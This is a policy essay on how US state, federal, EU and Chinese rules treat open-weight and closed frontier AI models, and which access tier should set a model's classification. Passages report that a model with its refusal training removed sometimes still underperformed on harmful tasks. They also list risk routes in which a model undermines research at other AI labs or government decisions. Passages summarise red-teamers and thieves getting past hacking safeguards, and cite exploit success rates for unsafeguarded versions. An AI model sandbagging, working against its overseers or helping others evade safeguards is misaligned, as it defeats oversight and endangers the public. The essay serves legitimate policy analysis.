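New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Before signing the law in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that align it more closely with SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The compute threshold is now 10^26 operations and, as in SB 53, the heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The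 Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the same main requirements in both states: published frameworks, transparency reports and reports of serious safety incidents.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, describes it as the third part of what looks like a coordinated set, with shared scope and definitions. The law also requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, which no other state does. Such audits could supply some of the outside evidence that any credit for access controls would need, but Illinois offers no lighter class of regulation in return.

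In all three states, a company's access controls matter mostly as part of what it promises. The company describes its safeguards in its framework and can be penalized for not following it. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The approach also lets closed developers rely on identity checks and open developers on testing before release, without ranking the two.

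### Executive Order 14409 and Congress

Under the federal Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, officials designate a "covered frontier model" by its results on classified tests of hacking ability, not by compute or revenue. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations could therefore qualify if it were good enough at hacking. This avoids the weakness of compute thresholds that GLM-5.3 illustrates, but developers will find it harder to predict whether a model is covered than under a compute threshold, because the tests are classified.

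The designation depends on what the model can do, so a developer cannot avoid it by keeping the weights private. Government access is voluntary, so the designation creates no duty that closed release could reduce. In practice, a request can still strongly influence a developer, as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol in June showed.

Congress has not settled whether federal law should replace the state rules. The draft Great American AI Act and a House bill, H.R. 9925, were still proposals at the start of December 2026, so neither changed a developer's class or duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but it also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced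 in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning them in November.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Does release mode affect designation? | Does it affect duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, automatic classification | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | No; the Commission rejects mitigations as grounds for exclusion | Yes; access controls count towards reducing risk |
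| EU AI Act, individual designation | Equivalent capabilities or impact | Yes; many business or end users can bring a model in | Yes, as above |
| EU Code of Practice | A provider's signature, for models already in the class | No | Yes; release strategy enters the risk assessment, and theft protection ends when the weights are public |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Partly; deployment to third parties triggers a transparency report, and internal use has its own reporting duty |
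| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | No | Partly, through transparency reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Shared scope and definitions with the other two states | No | The audit applies to closed and open developers alike |
| Executive Order 14409 | Results on classified hacking tests | No | No; government access is voluntary |
| Great American AI Act draft and H.R. 9925 | None in force | No effect while they remain proposals | No effect while they remain proposals |

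## Exemptions for open models against credit for closed ones

Supporters of lighter rules for closed models argue that published weights carry more risk, because nobody can monitor or cut off the people who download them. Yet the EU lifts several duties from some open models, and the White House's 2026 testing framework reportedly leaves open models out. A lawmaker who accepted every argument for lighter rules would relax them for closed models because developers can control them and for open models because anyone can inspect them, which could leave few duties for anybody. The two kinds of credit may conflict, depending on which duties each removes.

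### The EU exemption

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Article 53(2) exempts providers of models released under a free and open-source licence from the first two duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from appointing a representative.

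Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider may not monetise it and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. A research-only licence fails because it limits use. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) note in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that developers often use "open source" more loosely, and give Llama and Mistral Large as examples of models with restrictions on commercial use. An open-weight model can therefore miss the exemption even though its developer has no more control over downloaded copies than the developer of an exempt model.

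The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and innovation and that their openness already provides transparency. A company that builds on a downloaded model can examine its architecture and run its own tests. But the technical file also covers the training process, the training data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. The authorities can't learn most of that from the weights, so they lose some information under the exemption. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, which makes sense because weights don't show whose work a developer used.

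The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because publishing the weights does not fulfil their providers' extra duties, such as testing and incident reporting. The Commission treats 10^23 operations of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, so the exemption mostly benefits models between those two figures. Suppose a start-up publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations under a qualifying licence. It needs only a copyright policy and a training summary. If its next model takes 2 × 10^25 operations, the start-up must meet the full set of duties, even under the same licence.

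### The White House framework of August 2026

Under Executive Order 14409, officials designate covered models by their hacking ability, regardless of how the models are released. The framework that implements the order, however, appears to exempt open models. Officials went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August 2026, and people briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers only closed-source models whose abilities are state of the art and could endanger national security. It reportedly does not define "state of the art" or "national security risk", and it rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. Several news organisations have reported the exemption, but the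 White House has not published the text, so the details rest on unnamed sources.

Axios reports that during the government's review, which can last up to 30 days, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. Participation is voluntary, but some industry representatives consider it risky to release a model without the review, according to 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on American press accounts.

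The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) lists what the public and much of the industry still could not see: which models count, where the thresholds lie, and which "trusted partners" get early access. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration had still not released it. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wanted the framework published, and notes that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. Many developers who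 benefit from the exemption have probably never read the framework.

The exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times. A voluntary American program would have been hard to apply to them anyway. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross praised open-source AI and argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

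Officials soon qualified the exemption. On 12 August the magazine WIRED quoted a White House official who expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), which relayed the story on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, officials worried about a double standard in which only closed models could earn official approval. Businesses might then avoid open models, even cheaper ones, and American companies might stop developing them. But the officials also recognised that a test of up to 30 days could slow developers down. On 16 August the Russian technology site iXBT noted in *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) that the White House had published no revised text, threshold or starting date, so developers of open models had no new duty.

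Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights twelve days later. By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym. One test is weak evidence that it matched GPT-5.6 overall, but it suggests that the official's condition could be met very soon. The planned extension is also limited, since Z.ai has little reason to volunteer a model to the US government.

Officials have considered other measures for Chinese models. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported a proposal to make American companies disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have distilled American models. According to the November report, officials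 had not yet punished any Chinese AI company for distillation. Neither measure would involve testing models before release, although disclosure might reduce demand for Chinese ones.

Six American companies have signed a voluntary AI accord with the White House. In December, The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that they are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The reported commitments apply to companies and contain no exception for open models, though no Chinese developer has signed.

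### Earlier American rules, and a Chinese draft

The US Commerce Department had studied open weights two years earlier, as the 2023 executive order on AI required. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received more than 330 public comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* (Meyer and Tsang, 2024) describes the report's recommendation as collecting evidence, evaluating it, and then acting if necessary. The NTIA weighed the marginal risk of open weights against their benefits and found no case for immediate restrictions, but it kept the option of restricting access to some models later. The NTIA was not recommending an exemption, since no special duty on open models existed.

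After the Trump administration revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, federal policy moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release them and businesses to adopt them. The extension that the official described to WIRED would bring back part of the NTIA's approach, because testing would depend on evidence that open models had become dangerous enough to warrant it.

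California's Senate Bill 1047 of August 2024 was stricter. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to protect the models against "unsafe post-training modifications". Meyer and Tsang explain that the shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A developer might therefore have escaped it for copies that other people had downloaded, although they thought the meaning of "control" was unclear for published models. The modification duty would have been harder on open developers, because a hosting company can refuse to retrain a model, while a company that publishes weights lets anyone do so. Meyer and Tsang warned that uncertainty about this duty might hinder the release of powerful open models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Senate Bill 53, which replaced it a year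 later, requires published safety frameworks and incident reports but no shutdown capability.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule called the AI diffusion framework. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. The rule made sense as a way to protect secrets, because no licence can keep a file from a rival government once anyone can download it. But it had a strange result as a rule about misuse, since a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights.

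The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements applied, and later export policy has focused on hardware. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports the latest step, new rules in November that restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The government has also restricted access to hosted models. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, an order that would have been futile if people had already downloaded the weights.

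In October 2026, China proposed nearly the reverse of the 2025 rule. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft would restrict exports of models that meet technical thresholds, including 10^26 operations of compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The restrictions would not cover access through APIs, websites and apps. A Chinese company could therefore sell access to its best model abroad without an export licence, but might need one to share the weights with foreigners.

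China's draft is the clearest example so far of a government giving credit for closed access, but reducing misuse may not be its purpose. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the export catalogue as a list of technologies in which China's dominance gives Beijing leverage over other countries. The commerce ministry already requires companies to register such exports while it considers the final rules. It is unclear, according to ChinaTalk, what counts as exporting a model. One trigger is licensing technology abroad, which might cover weights that a company publishes under an open licence.

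### Why exempt open models at all?

The Commission's transparency argument justifies relief from duties to inform people, to the extent that publication informs them, but not relief from safety testing. A hospital that downloads a model can see its architecture, but doesn't know whether the model can write working attacks on hospital software until somebody tests it. Openness lets many outsiders run such tests, and regulators had a harder time testing Anthropic's Mythos than they would have had with a downloadable model. But outsiders can start only after publication, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

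Another argument for exempting open models is that they keep the market competitive, while rules favour large companies. Small laboratories can't afford the lawyers and secure facilities that OpenAI can. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". That fear is reasonable, but release mode is a poor way to identify small companies. Alibaba publishes weights and is enormous, while a start-up with a closed product gets no help from an open-model exemption. A revenue test like California's targets size directly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, said the exemption could boost Chinese open-source companies, which was "probably not what they want".

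Some duties also make no sense for a developer that has given up control of its model. Z.ai can't suspend a gang that runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers, and a law ordering it to do so would only punish it for having published the model. This justifies dropping duties that a developer can perform only while it controls the model, such as account bans, but not duties that come before release. The lack of later control supports stricter checks at that stage. As iXBT observed, evaluating open models beforehand matters much more than trying to restrict them afterwards. Yet the reported framework exempts open models from pre-release testing, when a government could still intervene.

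Marginal risk is a better defence of the August exemption. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that open models did not yet match the leading American ones. If that was also true of their hacking ability, most open releases added little to what attackers could already do, and the burden of a month of government testing would have outweighed the benefit. But an exemption based on marginal risk should end when open models catch up, and the White House official's plan to cover them once they reach the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6 fits this reasoning. The plan needs a threshold, and officials need to check each major open model against it before release, because a check two weeks afterwards would achieve nothing.

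Exemption can also hurt the models it is meant to help, as officials feared when they discussed a double standard. A bank choosing between a closed model that government experts have tested and an open one that no official has examined might pay more for the closed one. Letting open developers volunteer for the tests would remove that disadvantage.

### A game-theory model of openness rules

Exemptions may also change how developers release their models. Qiu and colleagues modelled this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist company that fine-tunes it for a particular market. The regulator first sets an openness threshold and a penalty for models below it. The penalty represents the cost of the duties that open models are exempt from. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how open to make the model, from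 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open with no restrictions on use), and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving it.

Openness costs the developer money that it could have earned by charging for access, and preparing an open release takes work. In return, the developer gains reputation and no longer pays to run the model for everybody. With a fixed division of revenue, the developer meets the threshold instead of staying closed if:

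penalty > θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

Here θ is the openness threshold, δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the developer's reputational gain from an open model, and c is the cost of running the model. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist's work and α₁ afterwards.

Suppose the developer keeps half the revenue of a closed model (δ = 0.5), the regulator sets the threshold at θ = 0.5, and ε and c are 0.15 and 0.01, two of the values that Qiu and colleagues use. If the specialist adds almost nothing, the developer will open a model with a performance of 1 when the penalty exceeds about 0.67. It will open a model with a performance of 5 only when the penalty exceeds about 3.35, because it has five times as much to lose.

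Qiu and colleagues predict that regulation can benefit both companies when the original model is weak, because greater openness lets the specialist improve it, leaving more revenue to share. With a strong model, moderate rules shift income from the developer to the specialist. If the openness threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so both companies lose and the model becomes no more open. When the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

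The EU exemption saves a provider some paperwork and the cost of a representative, which is little compared with what a leading model earns from subscriptions, so it should persuade few developers to publish their best models. Article 53(2) also doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The White House exemption is worth more because it lets developers skip a 30-day review. Still, a month's delay costs a leading laboratory much less than giving up most of the revenue from its main product, so this exemption would mainly influence developers who were already close to publishing.

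The formula also shows how the two kinds of credit interact, although Qiu and colleagues do not discuss credit for closed release. In the example, a penalty of 0.70 leads the developer of the weaker model to open it. If the regulator then cuts closed models' duties by 0.10 as a reward for access controls, the penalty falls to 0.60 and the developer keeps the model closed. The developer responds to the difference between the two sets of duties, so a regulator that lightens both may create incentives that cancel out.

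Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks, which they acknowledge a regulator must consider, so their model can't show how much openness is desirable. It also reduces openness to a single number and treats reputation as a constant, though reputation may be the main reason some strong models are open. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers gave up revenue by publishing their weights but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world. In the formula, these gains correspond to a high ε, which makes publishing attractive even for a capable model.

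### When both kinds of credit fit together

A regulator can give credit for both open and closed release if it asks, for each duty, whether the way a model is released already achieves the duty's purpose. It can then grant open models relief from some transparency duties, and models with controlled access relief from some misuse duties. The two credits conflict when the regulator applies them to the same duty or uses them to remove models from the regulated class.

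| Duty | Has open release already done the job? | Has closed release already done the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving technical information to companies that build on the model | Partly, because they can inspect and test it | No |
| Publishing a summary of the training content | No | No |
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | No, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards | No, and the credit for controls depends on the results |
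| Stopping misuse after release | No; the developer can't act on downloaded copies | Partly, if the controls work |

Neither open nor closed release is grounds for relaxing requirements to test a model for dangerous abilities. Without those tests, a regulator can't tell whether an open model is safe to publish or how strong the controls on a closed one need to be.

A duty that an open developer can't perform also shouldn't just disappear. If Z.ai can't ban users after publishing a model's weights, a regulator can ask it to show beforehand that the model remains acceptably safe once people have removed its refusals. The lower danger threshold that Tse and colleagues propose for open-weight models would have a similar effect. A developer that can't meet this condition could keep the model closed and fulfill the misuse duty by controlling access.

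By this standard the EU's arrangement is mostly consistent. Openness removes documentation duties for models below the systemic-risk class, and access controls count towards reducing risk for models within it, but neither takes a model out of the class. SB 1047 got the shutdown duty right because it required only what a developer could control. The White House framework, as reported, fails because it treats openness as grounds for leniency in a test of hacking ability. The planned extension would correct this for American developers if it took effect before their open models reached the frontier. China's draft restricts the transfer of weights but not hosted access, so it rewards control in the right place, whatever Beijing's motives.

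Some duties, such as publishing a report on a model's safety tests, both inform customers and help a regulator judge the danger of misuse. An open developer should still have to produce such a report, because access to the weights is a substitute only for the report's description of the model.

Many companies publish a model's weights and also sell access to it through their own API. Such a company may qualify for relief from documentation duties, but it can't claim credit for its account checks, because anyone it turns away can download the same model. The credit a company can claim also changes when it publishes the weights. When Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 as a service, its controls could have counted towards a misuse duty, but its promise to publish the weights could not yet have counted as transparency. Once the weights were published on 28 August, the controls would have stopped counting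 and the release could have started to count as transparency, so Z.ai would have had to complete the stricter tests for an open release by the 27th.

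## Which access tier should set the designation

A developer that hosts its model can offer several versions at once, so a regulator has to decide which version should determine the model's classification. Anthropic's June 2026 models, for example, share one set of weights, but the public Fable 5 has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, some of which Anthropic lifts for vetted users of Mythos 5. Two regulators who each tested only one version could classify the same model differently if they chose different versions.

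### How far apart the versions are

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models describes a test of the shared model with its safeguards off. Anthropic gave the model crashes found in Firefox 147 and asked it to build attacks that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%).

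The system card gives no hacking scores for Fable 5 because the model's classifiers fired consistently in the hacking tests. In results Anthropic published at launch, Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks with flagged requests blocked, but these tests included no attempts to get around the safeguards. In ordinary use, most of Anthropic's products instead pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, which wrote a working exploit in 8.8% of the Firefox trials.

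Biology is harder to judge. Anthropic treats the shared model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed defences against an invented crop disease. Two of the three biologists without specialist knowledge beat all three specialists. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

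The two versions hardly differ outside the protected subjects. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

The restricted versions also can't be ranked from most to least restricted, because each allows uses that the other blocks. Glasswing partners got the model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a version for biology researchers that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cybersecurity ones.

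OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a more direct comparison of the share of security tasks that the model completed with its standard safeguards and in the version for Daybreak Blue.

| Task | Standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test a customer's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even the Blue version fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced hacking work, so it was still heavily restricted. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government, had full access to Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI now reduces refusals on Astra only for organisations approved for Daybreak Red. It also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers high-risk than for the public, and separate rules for users it believes are under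 18. OpenAI therefore runs the same weights under at least five different sets of limits.

OpenAI classified Astra before deciding who would get which version. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it placed the model at the Critical level of hacking ability under its own safety rules, and then limited access to the model's most advanced abilities. The benchmark scores it published there came from the Daybreak Blue version.

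### Four possible rules

Suppose a law puts a model in a strict class if it writes a working exploit in more than half of the Firefox trials. This example uses Anthropic's actual scores with an invented threshold. A regulator could apply the law to the June models in four ways.

| Rule | Version that sets the class | Result for the June models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | The model with its safeguards off | Strict class for the whole model (88.4%) |
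| Least-restricted tier | The version with the fewest safeguards that anyone outside the developer can use | Strict class for the whole model, because partners have Mythos 5 |
| Majority tier | The version that most users have | No strict class, because Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 (8.8%) |
| Tier by tier | Each version separately | Strict class for Mythos 5 only |

The raw-capability and least-restricted-tier rules give the same result for hacking, because Anthropic gave its partners a version without the hacking safeguards. They give different results for biology. A biology threshold would have covered the model at launch under the raw-capability rule, but no customer had a version without the biology safeguards then. Under the least-restricted-tier rule, the threshold would therefore have covered the model only once the researchers' program opened, unless outside testers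 counted. Since the restrictions differ by subject, a regulator using the least-restricted-tier rule would have to find the weakest safeguards for each danger separately.

The majority rule can move a model into a lighter class as more people gain access to it. Suppose a developer gives an unrestricted version to 20 companies in April and a safeguarded version to the public in June. In April the companies are the only users, so their version puts the model in the strict class. In June most users have the safeguarded version, so the model leaves the strict class, even though the 20 companies still have the unrestricted version and millions more people can now try to get past the safeguards.

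Classifying each tier separately matches the law to what each customer gets, but some duties can't be divided by tier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a developer can't protect one against theft without protecting the other. Separate testing is also difficult. A regulator who tests Fable 5's hacking ability is largely testing its fallback model, Opus 4.8, and the result can change whenever Anthropic adjusts its classifiers or picks a new fallback.

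### The rules applied to hard cases

The table below covers cases where a developer offers the public a safeguarded version of a model that is below the legal threshold, but the model without safeguards is above it. The developer then gives someone else the unrestricted version or loses control of it.

| Who else has the unrestricted version | Raw capability | Least-restricted tier | Majority tier | Tier by tier |
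|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Strict | Light | Light | Light |
| 20 vetted companies | Strict | Strict | Light | Strict for their version only |
| The government only | Strict | Strict, if officials count as outsiders | Light | Strict for the government's version only |
| Safety evaluators, for two weeks | Strict | Strict | Light | Strict for a version that soon disappears |
| A reseller with unvetted customers | Strict | Strict | Light | Strict, but the tier looks smaller than it is |
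| A thief with a vetted user's login | Strict | Strict | Light | Strict for the tier the thief got into |

OpenAI's June preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, which went to about 20 partners, is close to the case of the vetted companies. The raw-capability rule looks harsh here because it puts a developer with 20 hand-picked customers in the same class as one that offers the unrestricted model to everybody. The least-restricted-tier rule has the same result. Tier-by-tier classification handles the case best, since it gives close attention to the companies' version but not the public one. The majority rule gives the developer no special duties for the companies' version, even if one of them is careless.

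The least-restricted-tier rule could discourage developers from giving governments the unrestricted versions they want. Under the June executive order, according to the Reuters report carried by TechCentral, developers may offer a covered model to the US government before trusted partners get it. A developer that volunteered an unrestricted copy would move into the strict class, which it could avoid by declining. Lawmakers could fix this by not counting officials as outsiders, but then an agency could use the unrestricted version indefinitely without the developer owing anyone a risk assessment. The raw-capability rule avoids the problem because the class doesn't depend on whether the developer cooperates.

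The least-restricted-tier rule works worst when the least restricted access goes to safety evaluators. Anthropic let outside specialists, including a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte, probe a version of the June model without its trained refusals. OpenAI lent SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, a version of Astra trained without the biology refusals. A developer that lends such versions learns more about its model, but this rule would give it a heavier class than a developer that allows no outside testing. Under the majority rule, lending would not change the model's class, but the class would depend on the safeguarded version even if evaluators showed that the model can design weapons. Tier-by-tier classification would give the evaluators' copy its own designation, and the paperwork might take longer than the evaluation.

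Under OpenAI's partner program for security firms, Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare are among the companies that will use its models to protect their customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In a hypothetical worse arrangement, an approved firm would resell access through a tool that lets anyone with a payment card prompt the unrestricted model. If 50,000 people bought the tool, the developer's records would still show one vetted company.

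Under the majority rule, the 50,000 buyers don't affect the designation as long as the public version has more users. Under tier-by-tier classification, the developer would report a vetted tier with one member, and a regulator might set light duties for it. The two rules that put the whole model in the strict class give the right designation, but the regulator still needs to know about the buyers to set the developer's duties. OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic. If customers had to use it, it would help a regulator count the end users.

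A stolen login has little effect on a model's class under any rule, but it shows the weakness of the majority rule. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for with Astra. If the public version completes 2.4% of exploit tasks and the stolen account's version completes 92%, a designation based on the public version doesn't reflect the capability the thief has obtained. Tier-by-tier classification works well here because duties such as protecting accounts would apply to the tier the thief entered.

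### The least-restricted tier as the deciding one

The main argument for the least-restricted-tier rule is that a capable attacker looks for the easiest route to a model's help. Astra's completion rates give a rough idea of the incentive. Someone who wants one exploit can ask the public version, with a 2.4% chance of success, or try to steal a login for a version that succeeds 92% of the time. If both attempts take the same effort, stealing is the better choice when it has more than about a 2.6% chance of working. The real break-even point is probably higher, because OpenAI's 2.4% comes from ordinary requests and an attacker would try to trick the model. Still, professional criminals already steal business accounts, and a regulator who looks only at the public version would be assuming that they won't steal these.

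The rule is also fairly easy to check. A regulator can ask for an account at that tier and test the version customers use. Measuring raw capability takes more work, because the developer has to supply a version with its refusals removed, and the removal is sometimes incomplete. Anthropic noticed that its version without refusal training still considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks, although the company thought this did not significantly affect its conclusions. But a regulator can check the least-restricted tier only if it knows the tier exists, and OpenAI declined to name the organisations with full access to Astra.

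Besides the trouble with evaluators, the rule has the problem that it treats a tier with 20 users the same as one with 100 million. Suppose that 1,500 people have the less restricted version of a model like Astra and 100 million have the public one, and that one user in 10,000 in each group asks once for an exploit to use in a crime. The public version would then supply about 240 exploits and the less restricted one, on average, fewer than one. Each user of the less restricted version adds about 38 times as much risk as a public user, but there are so few of them that, by this count, most of the harm comes from the public version despite its stronger safeguards.

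Wide use also creates dangers that don't come from weak safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, it added two routes to harm to its assessment of how the model might act against people's wishes: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions inside major governments. Neither had applied to Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. For these dangers, the version with the strictest safeguards matters most.

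Each argument is right about a different kind of attacker. Counting users gives a fair picture of opportunists, who take whatever is on offer, but a poor one of professionals, who choose where to attack. Neither argument is a good reason to leave a model out of the strict class when no outsider has the unrestricted version, which is the case where the least-restricted-tier rule and the raw-capability rule give different results. Safeguards on a public version can fail. The UK's AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions, and after about two more days it could sometimes get through several steps of an attack, though it had not extracted a complete long attack. Anthropic also thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unsafeguarded biology abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

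### A cap on users or an exception for purpose

Lawmakers could try to repair the least-restricted-tier rule by ignoring any tier below a certain size. With a cap of 20 users, a short preview would not push a model into the strict class. But the cap has to count people rather than companies, because each person's login can be stolen. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance per year of having their login stolen and misused. Among 20 people, the chance of at least one such theft in a year is about 2%. If 20 companies each have 75 approved users, as Anthropic allows in its Red Team tier, the chance is about 78%.

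Real programs are also larger than any cap that would keep the risk low. OpenAI reports that Daybreak includes thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations. Under the same assumption, a program with 3,000 users has a 95% chance of a theft within the year. A cap would give a developer that has reached it a reason to turn away the next hospital that applies, because admitting it would bring new duties for the whole model. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations need the best defensive tools, which suggests that this would happen often.

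The other fix is to ignore access given for a verified purpose. This works for evaluators because there are few of them, they have the model only briefly, and the developer can tell the regulator who they are and what they were asked to test. California's definition of deployment already excludes access given mainly for evaluation. The exception should cover only the access itself, so that the test results still count towards the designation.

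An exception for defenders would undo the rule. Every vetted tier for hacking exists for defensive work, so excluding defensive access would leave only the public version to set the designation, and the rule would in effect become the majority rule. A defensive purpose is also hard to verify, because the same exploit can be used to prove that a flaw is real or to prepare an attack. Even a verified purpose doesn't extend to someone who steals the defender's login.

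A regulator who classifies by raw capability needs neither fix. Lending the model to an evaluator, a ministry or a hospital leaves its class unchanged, so the developer has no reason to refuse. The drawback is that a developer with 20 careful customers falls in the strict class, so the regulator would have to adjust duties to the access tiers. For example, the least-restricted version might need hardware keys and a report on every lost login, while the public version might need repeated attempts to break its safeguards. Those duties depend heavily on the number of users and the strength of the checks, both of which can change every month without anyone reopening the classification.

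### The European Union's single model

The EU comes closest to the raw-capability rule. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with the large training run that builds its general abilities, and anything the provider later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after the model reaches the market. On this reading, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be one model with one classification. If OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber, its specialised model for Daybreak Red, by training GPT-5.6 further, they would be one model too.

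The duties apply to all versions of the model. The provider of a model in the strictest class has to assess and reduce risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Opening a new tier with fewer safeguards is plausibly such a decision, although the guidelines don't mention tiers. Under the guidelines, safeguards can't take a model out of the class, which rules out the majority rule for a model above the compute threshold.

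EU law differs from a pure raw-capability rule in two ways. It uses training compute as a proxy for testing a model with its safeguards off, so a model can enter the class before anyone has measured what it can do. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the class partly because many businesses use it, whereas a raw-capability rule ignores the number of users.

Most of the hard cases would not change the classification of a model already in the EU's strictest class. For example, letting ENISA test Mythos 5 did not move Anthropic's model into a stricter class, assuming it was already above the threshold. Under a literal least-restricted-tier rule, giving a European agency access could itself have put the model in the strictest class.

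## What fine-tuning access does to the case

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model. Each fine-tuning run produces another version, so customers may not be using the version a regulator tested. This weakens the case for lighter duties to the extent that the model's safety depended on its original training.

### How customers tune a model they can't download

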